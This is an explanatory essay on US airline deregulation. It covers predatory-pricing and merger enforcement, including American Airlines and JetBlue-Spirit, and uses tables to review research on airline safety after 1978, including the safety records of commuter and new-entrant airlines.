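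The committee concluded that some of the conduct was hard to reconcile with fair competition. It was especially suspicious of airlines that bypassed their own hubs to start nonstop flights on a newcomer's routes. Northwest announced such flights from Reno in 1993, just after Reno Air entered Minneapolis, Northwest's main hub. But the committee also found the draft's definition of a new entrant arbitrary and thought the draft's test relied too much on speculation about what an airline could have done instead.

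The Department of Transportation never adopted the draft. *DOT Backs Off Air Comp. Rules* (Cook, 2001) reported that the Department had received more than 5,000 comments. The Department's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Exclusionary Conduct* (2001), issued three days before the Clinton administration left office, maintained that airlines had at times tried to eliminate new competitors. But it concluded that markets differed too much for published guidelines and recommended developing standards case by case, which left any action to the next administration.

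### Why the government lost its case against American

The Justice Department sued American Airlines in May 1999 under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolization. To prove predatory pricing, the department had to show that American had priced below an appropriate measure of cost and had a dangerous probability of recouping its losses later. The government argued that American would recoup them partly on other Dallas routes, where its reputation would discourage other airlines from entering.

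The usual measure is average variable cost, which includes expenses that change with output, such as fuel, but not fixed ones. Bell, Greenfield and colleagues (2003) note in *United States v. AMR Corp* that airlines' average variable costs are very low, so even drastically reduced fares rarely fall below them.

An average over the whole route can also hide a loss on the added flights. Suppose three daily flights have variable costs of $30,000 and bring in $45,000. The airline adds a fourth that costs $10,000 but raises revenue by only $6,000. The new flight loses $4,000, but the route still passes the test because it takes in $51,000 against variable costs of $40,000.

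The government therefore proposed four tests based on American's internal accounts to isolate the cost of the added capacity. Two used a measure that included 97 to 99 percent of American's total costs, including part of the cost of its flight academy and general advertising, which did not depend on the extra flights. The courts ruled that this measure was not a valid substitute for the cost of adding capacity. The trial court treated the other two as tests of whether American had sacrificed profit. The appeals court said that one of these in effect counted as costs the profits American could have earned elsewhere, which might penalize a company for competing hard.

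American won without a trial in 2001, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 2003. It accepted that predation could be rational and that a test based on average variable cost might sometimes miss it, but found the government's alternative cost measures unsound. The court did not decide whether American could have recouped its losses, according to Mondaq's *American Airlines in Search of an Appropriate Measure of Cost for Predation*. The ruling therefore does not establish that American's response was harmless.

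The evidence on reputation was mixed. Five new low-cost airlines entered Dallas/Fort Worth between 1997 and 2000, so American had not deterred every new airline. But in May 2000 the low-cost airlines there together had 2.4 percent of boarding passengers, compared with American's 70 percent.

### The mergers the government allowed

The Transportation Department had authority over airline mergers from the CAB's closure until the end of 1988, and it approved every one it reviewed. There were nineteen between 1985 and 1987, according to the Heritage Foundation. The Justice Department could only advise, and it recommended blocking several, including Northwest's purchase of Republic, which gave Northwest 79 percent of departures from Minneapolis, and TWA's purchase of Ozark, which gave TWA 85 percent of departures from St. Louis.

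Republic might not have survived long on its own, but The American Prospect's essay argues that it did not have to merge with its closest competitor, Northwest. Northwest could offer the highest price because the deal eliminated a rival as well as adding aircraft and gates.

Brueckner and Spiller (1988), in *Competition and Mergers in Airline Networks*, made a case for such mergers. In their model, a rival on one route into a hub takes local passengers away, and the hub airline switches to a smaller aircraft. Its cost per seat rises, so connecting passengers from every other city pay more. A merger reverses this, and under some conditions the gains across the network outweigh the losses to local passengers. The Justice Department considered these gains irrelevant because they fell outside the market that lost competition and because airlines could achieve them in other ways. Brueckner and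 Spiller disagreed on both points. The cost of splitting traffic is real, but their result is theoretical and depends on cost per seat falling steeply as aircraft get larger, and they did not measure what happened to fares.

The evidence on fares is less favorable to the merging airlines. E. Han Kim and Vijay Singal studied fourteen mergers from 1985 to 1988 and found in 1993 that fares on the merging airlines' routes rose by about 9 percent relative to comparable routes. The two disputed mergers are harder to interpret. Fares rose after the merger in Minneapolis but not in St. Louis, where Southwest entered, yet in 1988 fares in both cities exceeded the national average by similar margins.

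The Justice Department took over merger review after 1988 and applied stricter standards. Until 2008 most successful mergers involved an airline in serious financial trouble, and the threat of a lawsuit led United and US Airways to abandon their planned merger. The government then allowed Delta, United and Southwest to merge with large competitors. It sued to stop American's merger with US Airways in 2013 but settled when the airlines agreed to give up slots and gates at crowded airports, mostly to low-cost rivals. The settlement reduced one barrier to entry but left the merged airline's network intact.

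ITIF disputes that these later mergers harmed passengers. It cites an analysis by the consulting firm Compass Lexecon that found a small, steady increase in the average number of competitors per city pair. This is a fair reply to critics who rely only on national market shares. However, a count of competitors doesn't show whether a low-fare airline has replaced a high-fare one, or the reverse. That question was central to the government's next major case.

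### Spirit and the merger that a court blocked

JetBlue agreed in July 2022 to buy Spirit for $3.8 billion. The Justice Department sued, arguing that Spirit's presence on a route forced other airlines, including JetBlue, to lower their fares. In January 2024 Judge William Young blocked the purchase as anticompetitive and wrote, "To those dedicated customers of Spirit, this one's for you." Spirit filed for bankruptcy later that year and closed in May 2026.

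Critics of the ruling link it directly to Spirit's failure. The libertarian magazine Reason argues that the government helped doom Spirit's attempts to save itself, though it does not treat the ruling as the only cause. JetBlue's money would have helped Spirit's shareholders, and JetBlue might have kept many of the aircraft and jobs. But JetBlue intended to absorb Spirit, so passengers would have lost an independent competitor either way. JetBlue would also have taken on a large purchase while it was struggling itself.

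Frontier was another possible buyer for Spirit. It had made an offer before JetBlue outbid it, Spirit turned it down again in early 2025, and talks that December ended without a deal. Frontier's former chief executive, Barry Biffle, said Spirit could have survived if it had accepted a Frontier offer. Biffle had an obvious interest in saying so, and a merger of the two best-known ultra-low-fare airlines would also have raised competition problems.

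Spirit was already in decline when rising fuel prices forced it to close. Jet fuel rose from $2.12 a gallon in February 2026 to $4.16 in May, after the United States went to war with Iran. Spirit blamed oil prices when it closed, but it had already filed for bankruptcy twice, and weeks before the war at least two large airlines reportedly expected it to shut within days. Its competitors also paid more for fuel.

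Engine problems had already hurt Spirit. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney disclosed a defect in engines that powered many of Spirit's newest aircraft, and Spirit had to ground some of them for long inspections. Spirit valued its compensation at $150 million to $200 million through the end of 2024, but it still had fewer aircraft over which to spread its overhead. JetBlue also grounded aircraft because of the defect, but it continued to operate.

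The large airlines' basic economy fares fit the third view best. Delta introduced them in the early 2010s, and American and United followed in 2017. Like American's limited discounts in 1985, these fares let a large airline compete for the most price-conscious passengers without cutting everyone else's fare. Large airlines also offered more daily flights to choose from if a passenger's plans changed. But Spirit made a profit in 2019, so basic fares alone did not ruin it. They may have mattered more after the pandemic, when Spirit's costs were higher and too many airlines were flying to its main leisure destinations.

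Spirit's own decisions made it less able to cope. It kept expanding after it stopped being profitable, and it held out for JetBlue's higher offer despite the legal risk. Its first bankruptcy reduced its debt but left its fleet and network largely unchanged, and it filed again five months after emerging. Most likely, a weakened business model and heavy obligations brought Spirit close to failure, and the ruling against the JetBlue merger removed one possible rescue. The case fits poorly with the view that weak merger control is to blame, because the government enforced the law strictly and the competitor it was protecting closed anyway.

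### Barriers or bad decisions?

Aggressive responses from incumbents could limit where new airlines grew, but an airline driven off a route did not necessarily go out of business. Cooper lists thirteen routes from which, according to 25 state attorneys general, dominant airlines had driven one of six newcomers: Frontier, Reno, Vanguard, ValuJet, Spirit and Western Pacific. Western Pacific closed in 1998 and Vanguard in 2002, and American bought Reno. But Frontier is still flying, Spirit lasted until 2026, and ValuJet, renamed AirTran, competed at Delta's Atlanta hub until Southwest bought it.

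Southwest's success fits both explanations. Borenstein and Rose attribute it to high productivity, tight cost control and carefully paced growth, which suggests other entrants could have done better. But they note that Southwest avoided direct competition at dominated airports until fairly recently. If the best-run low-cost airline stayed away from those airports for years, poor management at other airlines cannot be the only reason so few newcomers established themselves there.

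Thin capital and barriers to entry also make each other worse. An entrant with two years of cash can wait for an incumbent to end a money-losing fare war that would bankrupt an entrant with three months of cash. The Transportation Department observed that large airlines seldom used their most aggressive tactics against Southwest, which had the money to wait. Assigning a fixed share of the failures to barriers and the rest to mistakes is therefore misleading.

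A fairer test would compare entrants with similar costs, cash and growth rates that differed in whether they faced a dominant airline with control of the gates. Snider and Williams's study of airport financing comes closest. It suggests that better access increases competition, but it does not show that the entrants would have lasted. Barriers explain fairly well why low-cost airlines stayed small at the big hubs for so long, but much less about companies such as Braniff and People Express, which took on more routes, aircraft or acquisitions than their finances could support.

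## Did flying become more dangerous after 1978?

Critics of deregulation expected it to make flying more dangerous. They thought price competition would reduce spending on maintenance and training, crowded hubs would cause collisions, and riskier propeller aircraft would replace jets on flights to small towns.

Accidents could have become more frequent, or they could have kept falling but more slowly than under the old rules. Suppose the accident rate had been falling by 8 percent a year and then fell by only 2 percent a year. After ten years it would be 18 percent lower, but almost twice as high as it would have been if the earlier decline had continued.

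Accidents did not become more frequent in the first decade. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, found that large jet airlines had 36 percent fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. It is much harder to tell whether the improvement slowed.

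### Did safety improve more slowly?

Comparing single years is almost useless for judging whether flying became more dangerous. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists one death on large US airlines in 1980 and 526 in 1985, although accidents rose only from 19 to 21.

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, looked instead at the trend in accident rates from 1955 to 1990. Rose, who later wrote the survey of airline markets with Borenstein, used the logarithm of the rate, which turns a steady percentage decline into a straight line. In simplified form, the test was:

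log(accidents per departure) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × years since deregulation

Accidents were becoming rarer, so *b* is negative. If deregulation had slowed the improvement, *c* would be positive, but its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A version of the model that allowed for a one-time jump after 1978 showed no evidence of one either. A trend fitted only to the years before deregulation also predicted the later rates closely, although the rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it.

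*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) repeated this kind of test with data up to 1996 and again found no break in the trend. But when Savage extended the 1960–78 trend forward, actual accident rates, which had stopped falling around 1980, were well above it. The table shows the average yearly change in large airlines' accident rates in each decade.

| Period | Accidents per departure | Passenger deaths per mile |
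|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4% | −3.7% |
| 1960s | −5.6% | −14.1% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.4% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | −4.3% (1980s and 1990s combined) |
| 1990s, to 1996 | +0.8% | |

The choice of starting year probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Accidents per departure hardly fell in the 1950s, so a trend starting in 1955 falls less steeply than one starting in 1960, when jets were replacing propeller airliners. With only a few dozen accidents a year, a regression can also miss a real slowdown in the decline.

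Deaths per mile kept falling because trips grew longer and crashes became more survivable. A passenger's risk per mile is roughly the chance of an accident on a flight, multiplied by the share of passengers who die in an accident, divided by the length of the trip. The average trip grew from 825 miles in 1978 to 990 in the mid-1990s. That alone would reduce deaths per mile by 17 percent, but it isn't a real gain in safety, since most of the danger is in taking off and landing. The average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the 1990s.

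Savage doubts that deregulation caused accident rates to level off. The large safety gains of the 1960s and 1970s had come from jets and better air traffic control, and nothing comparable followed. In 1996, Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the backbone of the domestic fleet, and air traffic control technology had not changed since 1980. Blaming deregulation would require showing that it held back new technology. Savage thinks airlines would probably have kept these aircraft without deregulation, because the designs were successful and fuel had become cheaper.

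Deregulation may have slowed the improvement in safety somewhat, but the trend alone can't show that it did. Under the CAB, airlines competed partly by buying newer aircraft, so a protected industry might have replaced its jets sooner. But people in aviation still disagreed in the 1990s about whether the newest generation of jets was any safer.

### What caused the accidents?

If airlines were neglecting maintenance after deregulation, a larger share of accidents should have started with equipment failure. *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1987) classifies accidents by initial cause, using reports from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates them. The table shows accidents per million departures on the domestic flights of trunk and local service airlines.

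| Main contributing factor | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seat belt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private and other general aviation aircraft | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
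| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Equipment failures fell from 28 percent of accidents to 18 percent. This change is more useful for judging deregulation's effect on safety than the overall decline in accidents, because accidents were already becoming rarer before 1978. Accidents classed as "other" increased partly because the category includes nine recent accidents whose causes the NTSB had not yet released.

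Oster and Zorn had to use some judgment in classifying accidents. For example, when a pilot might have avoided an accident in bad weather by reacting perfectly, they usually attributed it to the weather. They used the same criteria for both periods, so this should not affect the comparison much. A bigger problem is that newer aircraft are better designed and break down less often, so equipment failures could have fallen even if airlines were doing less maintenance.

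Rose describes a study in which D. Mark Kennet followed the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the airlines waited longer between visits to the maintenance shop, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. That suggests the airlines had cut unnecessary maintenance, at least on these engines, but the sample is small.

Most accidents in the table did not kill anyone. Among the trunk airlines, passenger deaths per million boardings were essentially unchanged, at 0.36 before deregulation and 0.38 afterward, although fatal accidents per departure fell. A few large crashes can keep the death rate up even when crashes become rarer.

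Kip Viscusi's study of injuries to airline workers and Morrison and Winston's study of airlines' insurance premiums also found no evidence of harm. Moses and Savage note that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record. This makes premiums a poor guide to any one airline's safety but a reasonable check on the industry's.

Reports of near collisions in the air were less reassuring. The number per departure fell 44 percent from 1980 to 1982, then rose to 41 percent above its 1980 level by 1987. Pilots make these reports voluntarily, and news coverage and labor disputes can affect how many they file. But accidents involving air traffic control were so rare that the risk of a collision could have risen for several years without one occurring.

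### Small aircraft and the two sets of safety rules

Deregulation allowed jet airlines to leave small towns, where commuter airlines with propeller aircraft often replaced them. Some critics portrayed the commuter airlines as 10 to 30 times as dangerous as the jet airlines. Oster (2012) recalls in *Airline Safety After Deregulation* that Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, told the commuter airlines in 1980 that their record was unacceptable "no matter how you cook or juggle the statistics."

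The most alarming comparisons of commuter and jet flights used deaths per passenger-mile, which makes short flights look worse because few accidents happen while cruising. Landing takes about 1 percent of flight time and accounts for 46 percent of accidents, while cruising takes 57 percent of the time and accounts for 6 percent. The average jet flight was six times as long as the average commuter flight, so its passengers traveled many more miles for each takeoff and landing. Per boarding, commuter passengers were a little over three times as likely to die as trunk airline passengers in 1979–85.

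Even that comparison exaggerates the effect of losing jet service. The twenty largest commuter airlines provided most of the replacement flights, and their death rate was about half that of commuter airlines overall. On 60 routes where commuter airlines replaced jets, the average number of intermediate stops on the way to a hub also fell from 0.59 to 0.30. Rose uses these figures to calculate the risk of a whole trip.

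| | Trunk jets | Large commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Average takeoffs per trip | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| Passenger deaths per million trips | 0.60 | 0.87 |

A trip on a large commuter airline was therefore about 45 percent riskier. However, local service airlines, not trunks, had flown 45 of the 60 routes. Their death rate was about the same as the large commuters' in 1970–78, at 0.65 per million boardings, but far lower in 1979–85, at only 0.01. The comparison depends on the period chosen because a handful of crashes largely determines the result.

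Hubs also made some passengers take more flights per trip. Passengers changed planes on 27.3 percent of trips in 1978 and 32.8 percent in 1990, which raised the number of flights per trip by about 4 percent if all other trips were nonstop. Rose calculates that accident risk fell by 54 percent per flight between the decade before deregulation and the decade after, and by 52 percent per trip when the extra flights are counted.

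Commuter flying became much safer after 1978. That year the FAA strengthened its Part 135 rules on pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and equipment, an effort it had begun in the early 1970s for reasons unrelated to deregulation. The table shows passenger deaths per million boardings.

| Commuter airlines by size | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
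| 21st to 50th | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| All commuter airlines | 2.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |

The immediate improvement came at the smaller airlines. The new FAA rules could explain this, since the largest airlines were already doing most of what the rules required. The largest airlines improved in the late 1980s, when they were getting better aircraft. Savage attributes most of the improvement to this change in equipment. Turboprops, which use turbine engines to drive their propellers, grew from 23 percent of the commuter fleet in 1978 to 72 percent in 1994. Deregulation probably contributed to this shift, because growing traffic made larger and more modern aircraft worth buying.

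Passengers on aircraft with 30 or fewer seats still had less protection than those on larger ones. In March 1997 the FAA extended the stricter Part 121 rules to scheduled passenger aircraft with ten or more seats. Those rules then covered more than 98 percent of flying on commuter airlines.

This change makes later statistics easy to misread. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data*, commuter aircraft had 1.86 accidents per 100 million miles in 1996 and 15.76 in 1998. The rate rose even though accidents fell from 11 to 8, because most of the flying had moved to Part 121, which reduced the miles in the commuter category by more than 90 percent.

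The looser rules, known as Part 135, still cover the smallest commuter aircraft, along with charters, air tours and air ambulances. The NTSB (2024) reviewed more than 500 Part 135 accidents from 2010 to 2022 and found continuing safety weaknesses in these operations.

### Did cheaper flights save lives on the roads?

Driving is far more dangerous than flying. In the late 1980s, car travel had 12.8 deaths per billion passenger-miles and airline travel had 0.27. If lower fares and more frequent flights led people to fly instead of drive, deregulation could have saved lives even if it made flying slightly less safe.

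Richard McKenzie and John Warner estimated that deregulation had reduced car travel by nearly 4 percent, or 43 billion miles a year, and saved about 1,700 lives annually. Rose found this implausible. With two people in each car, the airlines would have gained 86 billion passenger-miles a year from former drivers. But their total annual traffic grew by only about 70 billion passenger-miles between 1975 and 1980 and 140 billion by 1985, and some of that must have been new travel. The method was also weak because it compared driving before and after deregulation, so the estimate could have included changes caused by the oil shocks rather than by cheaper flights.

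Lance Bylow and Savage instead estimated how air fares and the number of flights affected driving between cities. They calculated that deregulation had lowered fares by 8.6 percent and increased departures by 6.7 percent, which reduced car travel by 2.2 percent. After adjusting for the kinds of roads and drivers involved, they estimated that deregulation prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year between 1978 and 1988.

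Savage compares this with the extra deaths that deregulation may have caused in the air.

| Effect of deregulation | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Financially weak airlines | +2.5 |
| Commuter aircraft replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | −205 to −307 |
| Net effect | −193 to −298 |

These are rough estimates. The commuter figure uses average death rates for all Part 135 airlines, although the larger, safer ones provided most of the replacement service. If 8.5 million passengers a year switched to commuter airlines, Savage's lower assumption, Rose's risks per trip imply about two extra deaths a year. The table also leaves out plane crash deaths among people who switched from driving to flying. At the rates above, shifting enough travel from road to air to prevent 200 to 300 road deaths would add about four to six deaths in the air.

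The road estimate is much less certain. Nobody asked the new passengers how they would otherwise have traveled, and the model used only 24 years of national data. The result also depends on who stopped driving and where. Rural roads had a death rate 50 percent above the national average, while people of the age and sex of typical airline passengers were 24 percent less likely than average to die when they drove. Above all, the estimate assumes that deregulation caused the 8.6 percent fall in fares. If fares would have fallen almost as much anyway, the benefit would be much smaller.

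Still, the extra deaths in the air would outweigh the road deaths avoided only if the road estimate were more than ten times too high. Deregulation therefore probably saved lives overall, provided it lowered fares or added flights. That doesn't excuse avoidable plane crashes, because better oversight of the airlines could have prevented some of them without sending people back to their cars.

### The safety record since the 1990s

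The gap between accidents and deaths that Savage noticed continued after 1996. The table combines yearly figures from the NTSB's *Aviation Statistical Reports* for all Part 121 airlines, including cargo and charter flights, and excludes deliberate acts such as the September 11 attacks.

| Period | All accidents per million departures | Fatal accidents per million departures | Number of fatal accidents |
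|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 3.3 | 0.42 | 17 |
| 1997–2001 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 2002–2006 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 9 |
| 2007–2011 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 6 |

The accident rate was only slightly lower at the end of this period than at the beginning, but the rate of fatal accidents fell by about 70 percent. The move of commuter aircraft to Part 121 may explain part of the increase in the late 1990s, but it can't explain all of it, because the accident rate had already nearly doubled between 1992 and 1996.

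"Accident" is also a broad category. The official definition in NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* (2026) includes any event on a flight that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. If a passenger breaks a leg in turbulence, that counts as an accident, just as a crash does. The fatal accident rate better measures the danger passengers fear most, but fatal accidents are now so rare that the rate changes sharply from year to year.

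On 12 February 2009 a plane operated by the regional airline Colgan Air stalled and crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York. The crash killed 50 people, all but two of those who died in Part 121 accidents that year. The country then went almost sixteen years without another major airline crash, according to CNN, apart from that of a South Korean airliner at San Francisco in 2013. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports that nobody died on a scheduled US airline in 2024.

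Even 2024 had a near-disaster. In January a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, with 177 people aboard. Eight people had minor injuries. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) attributes the blowout to four bolts that were already missing when the airline received the aircraft. The fault was in manufacturing, which the FAA continued to regulate after airline deregulation.

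The long run without a major crash ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died, in the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes a helicopter route that passed directly beneath the path of landing airliners, with no procedure to keep them apart. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyze them adequately or act in time. The Army had not noticed that its helicopters were regularly flying above the permitted height.

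The airline's fares and the ease of starting an airline had little to do with these failures. Heavy traffic did contribute, by making it harder for controllers to watch for conflicts. But the FAA still limits hourly flights at Reagan National, and it was responsible for the airspace both before and after 1978. *New Army report reveals systemic failures leading to deadly DCA mid-air collision* (Bash, 2026) reported in October that the Army's own investigation also found systemic failures. Some changes followed the collision, but *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) found that aircraft were still getting too close to one another that August.

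Travel Radar's *more fatal aviation accidents in 2026 but fewer deaths* (2026) recorded only one fatal accident on a commercial aircraft worldwide that year up to mid-June, which involved a Canadian regional flight in New York and killed two people. Passenger death rates leave out cargo flights, which have also had serious accidents. A cargo jet crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025. Carter (2026), in *NTSB chief details 'utter devastation' in deadly Amazon Air crash*, reports that an Amazon Air plane at Miami hit a van on the airport grounds in September 2026, broke through the fence and struck an SUV outside.

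## Were the new airlines less safe than the old ones?

The entrants of the early 1980s flew only about 5 percent of domestic jet flights, so the industry-wide record is weak evidence of how safe they were. The industry could have become safer overall even if these airlines were more dangerous than the rest.

Researchers' estimates for new airlines range from less than half the accident rate of established airlines to twelve times their risk of death. The results differ largely because researchers counted different kinds of accidents and classed different airlines as new. Young airlines probably had more safety problems than older ones, but there is too little evidence to show how many more people died as a result.

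### Three fatal accidents

The most alarming result is from *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989), which found that the new jet airlines had twelve times the trunk carriers' death risk per flight in 1979–86, a statistically significant difference. Only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had just one.

They calculated death risk by adding up the fraction of passengers who died on each flight and dividing by the number of flights. The result is the chance that someone who picks a flight at random will die on it. Higgins (1987) lists the accidents in *Airline Safety*, the master's thesis that preceded the article.

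| Entrant | Accident | Passengers killed | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Florida | Boeing 737, Washington, January 1982 | 70 of 74 | 0.95 |
| World Airways | DC-10, Boston, January 1982 | 2 of 196 | 0.01 |
| Midwest Express | DC-9, September 1985 | 31 of 31 | 1.00 |

The entrants' fractions add up to 1.96. Rose gives their death risk as 1 in 870,000, which implies about 1.7 million flights. The established airlines had five fatal accidents over the same years, with fractions adding up to about 2.9, in roughly 34 million flights, a risk of 1 in 11.8 million. These figures put the ratio of the two risks closer to fourteen than twelve, probably because they include the local service airlines as well as the trunks.

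Nearly all of the entrants' risk comes from two crashes. Without the Midwest Express crash, the ratio would fall by about half. The World Airways accident hardly affects the ratio, because almost everyone on board survived.

Barnett and Higgins also concluded that the entrants had canceled nearly half of the recent improvement in domestic jet safety. They estimated that without the entrants, the death risk would have been 1 in 11.8 million instead of 1 in 7.4 million. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, objected that this assumes deregulation did nothing to make the older airlines safer. The older airlines did most of the extra flying after 1978, and they may have learned from it. Even without deregulation, a reformed CAB might have let in some new airlines.

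McKenzie strongly supported deregulation, but the objection is fair. It applies to the estimate of deregulation's total effect, not to the comparison between new and old airlines. If airlines become safer with experience, that is a reason to expect new ones to be more dangerous, as McKenzie acknowledged.

### Results from other measures

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 entrants with 20 established airlines from 1982 to 1985. The entrants had a higher average accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The entrants did about as well in FAA inspections, and there was weak evidence that they spent relatively more on maintenance. They also reported fewer near collisions, although Rose notes that they may have been less likely to report them.

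Oster and Zorn found a clear difference only in fatal accidents. In 1979–85, the airlines they called "other jet carriers" had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 for both the trunks and the local service airlines. The other jet carriers' total accident rate was 3.31, compared with 2.38 for the trunks, but the difference was not significant.

The economist William Evans reached the most favorable result for the entrants in a study of 105 airlines from the early 1970s to 1987. Rose calculated from his statistical model, which allowed for other differences between the airlines, that entrants' total accident rate was 44 percent of the established airlines' rate. Evans suggested that regulators may have watched newly certified airlines more closely.

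The table compares the results. A ratio above 1 means that the entrants did worse.

| Measure | Entrants | Established airlines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death risk per flight, 1979–86 (Barnett and Higgins) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 11.8 million | About 12 to 14 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures, 1979–85 (Oster and Zorn) | 0.90 | 0.22 | 4.1 |
| All accidents per million departures, 1979–85 (Oster and Zorn) | 3.31 | 2.38 (trunks) | 1.4 |
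| Passenger deaths per million boardings, 1979–85 (Oster and Zorn) | 0.42 | 0.38 (trunks) | 1.1 |
| All accidents, adjusted for other differences (Evans) | – | – | 0.44 |

The first and fourth rows both measure a passenger's risk of dying and probably rest on the same three entrant crashes, but they give very different impressions. One reason is aircraft size. When an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in 1979, all 259 passengers died. That crash counts the same as Midwest Express's, which killed 31, in the death-risk calculation, but more than eight times as much in deaths per boarding. The trunks flew bigger aircraft, so deaths per boarding makes them look worse. Death risk per flight is the better guide to how often an airline has a disaster, because the number of people on board depends mostly on the size of the aircraft.

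Total accidents are more numerous, but many are weak evidence of how well an airline is run. Nearly 30 percent of the trunks' accidents in 1979–85 were injuries to passengers who had not fastened their seat belts. If new airlines were worse at training pilots but no worse at dealing with seat belts, the total accident rate would partly hide the problem. Oster and Zorn found a higher rate of pilot-error accidents among the entrants (0.60 per million departures, against 0.16 for the trunks), but the entrants' rate is based on only two accidents.

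The lack of a significant difference in total accidents does not show that the two groups were equally safe. Oster and Zorn's rates imply that their newer group had 11 accidents in about 3.3 million departures. If accidents are treated as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution, the 95 percent interval for that group's rate runs from about 1.7 to 5.9 per million departures. The trunks and local service airlines together had a rate of 2.4, so the newer group's rate could have been anywhere from almost a third lower to more than twice as high.

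### Which airlines were new?

Of the three entrants that had fatal accidents, only Midwest Express was founded after deregulation. The measured safety record of new airlines, like their number, depended heavily on whether researchers included older charter and intrastate companies.

| Airline | Background | How researchers classified it |
|---|---|---|
| World | Charter airline | New (Higgins, Oster and Zorn) |
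| Air Florida | Intrastate airline | New, because it grew more than fivefold (Higgins) |
| Pacific Southwest (PSA) | Intrastate airline flying since the late 1940s | Established (Kanafani and Keeler); grouped with the new airlines (Oster and Zorn) |
| Southwest | Intrastate airline flying since 1971 | New (Kanafani and Keeler); established by the 1990s (Savage) |
| Braniff and Continental after bankruptcy | Former trunk carriers | New (Kanafani and Keeler) |
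| America West and Midwest Express | Founded after 1978 | New in the 1980s (Higgins); established by the 1990s (Savage) |

Higgins counted an existing jet airline as new only if it had expanded at least fivefold after deregulation. That rule included Air Florida but excluded PSA, Southwest and AirCal. It makes some sense if rapid growth is the danger, but it can't be used to test whether entry itself was dangerous, because the excluded airlines had also been free to expand between states and had done so with fewer accidents.

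Oster and Zorn's broader group covered 3.3 million departures, compared with 1.7 million in the narrower group. Spreading the same three accidents over the larger number lowers the death risk to about 1 in 1.7 million. That is still seven times the established airlines' risk, but half the narrower group's.

How World is classified matters more for the number of fatal accidents. Oster and Zorn's group had three, including World's, in 3.3 million departures. At the established airlines' rate, it would be expected to have 0.7, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. If World counts as an established airline, the group has only two fatal accidents, and the chance of two or more is about 17 percent. The number of departures barely changes, because World flew so few scheduled flights. Both percentages are also calculated as if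 the established airlines' rate were known exactly, although it is based on only a handful of accidents.

Rose considered how to define a new airline a central problem, and asked whether World Airways belonged with a new company like People Express or an experienced one like PSA. Evans's result was about the same whether or not former charter and intrastate airlines counted as new. The definition matters most for fatal accidents, but no one had made a similar check for them.

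### The government's 1996 study

In 1996, GAO instead defined new airlines by age, counting an airline as new during its first five years of scheduled domestic service and as established after that. Southwest had been flying between states for almost two decades by then, so it no longer made sense to treat it as a newcomer. At the FAA's suggestion, GAO also counted as established any airlines recertified after a major change and any former air taxi companies.

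The study covered 1990 to 1994 and included 79 new airlines, of which 29 flew large aircraft and 50 flew commuter aircraft. It used NTSB data on accidents and FAA data on incidents, which are lesser events that affect or could affect safety, such as engine malfunctions. It left out incidents that airlines could not control, including bird strikes and lightning. It also counted the enforcement actions the FAA started when it suspected a violation. Rates are per 100,000 departures.

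| Airlines | Departures | Accidents | Accident rate | Incident rate | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, large aircraft | 295,637 | 4 | 1.35 | 11.5 | 64.3 |
| Established, large aircraft | 33,539,748 | 102 | 0.30 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| New commuters | 1,866,002 | 9 | 0.48 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Established commuters | 16,943,588 | 78 | 0.46 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| All new | 2,161,639 | 13 | 0.60 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
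| All established | 50,483,336 | 180 | 0.36 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

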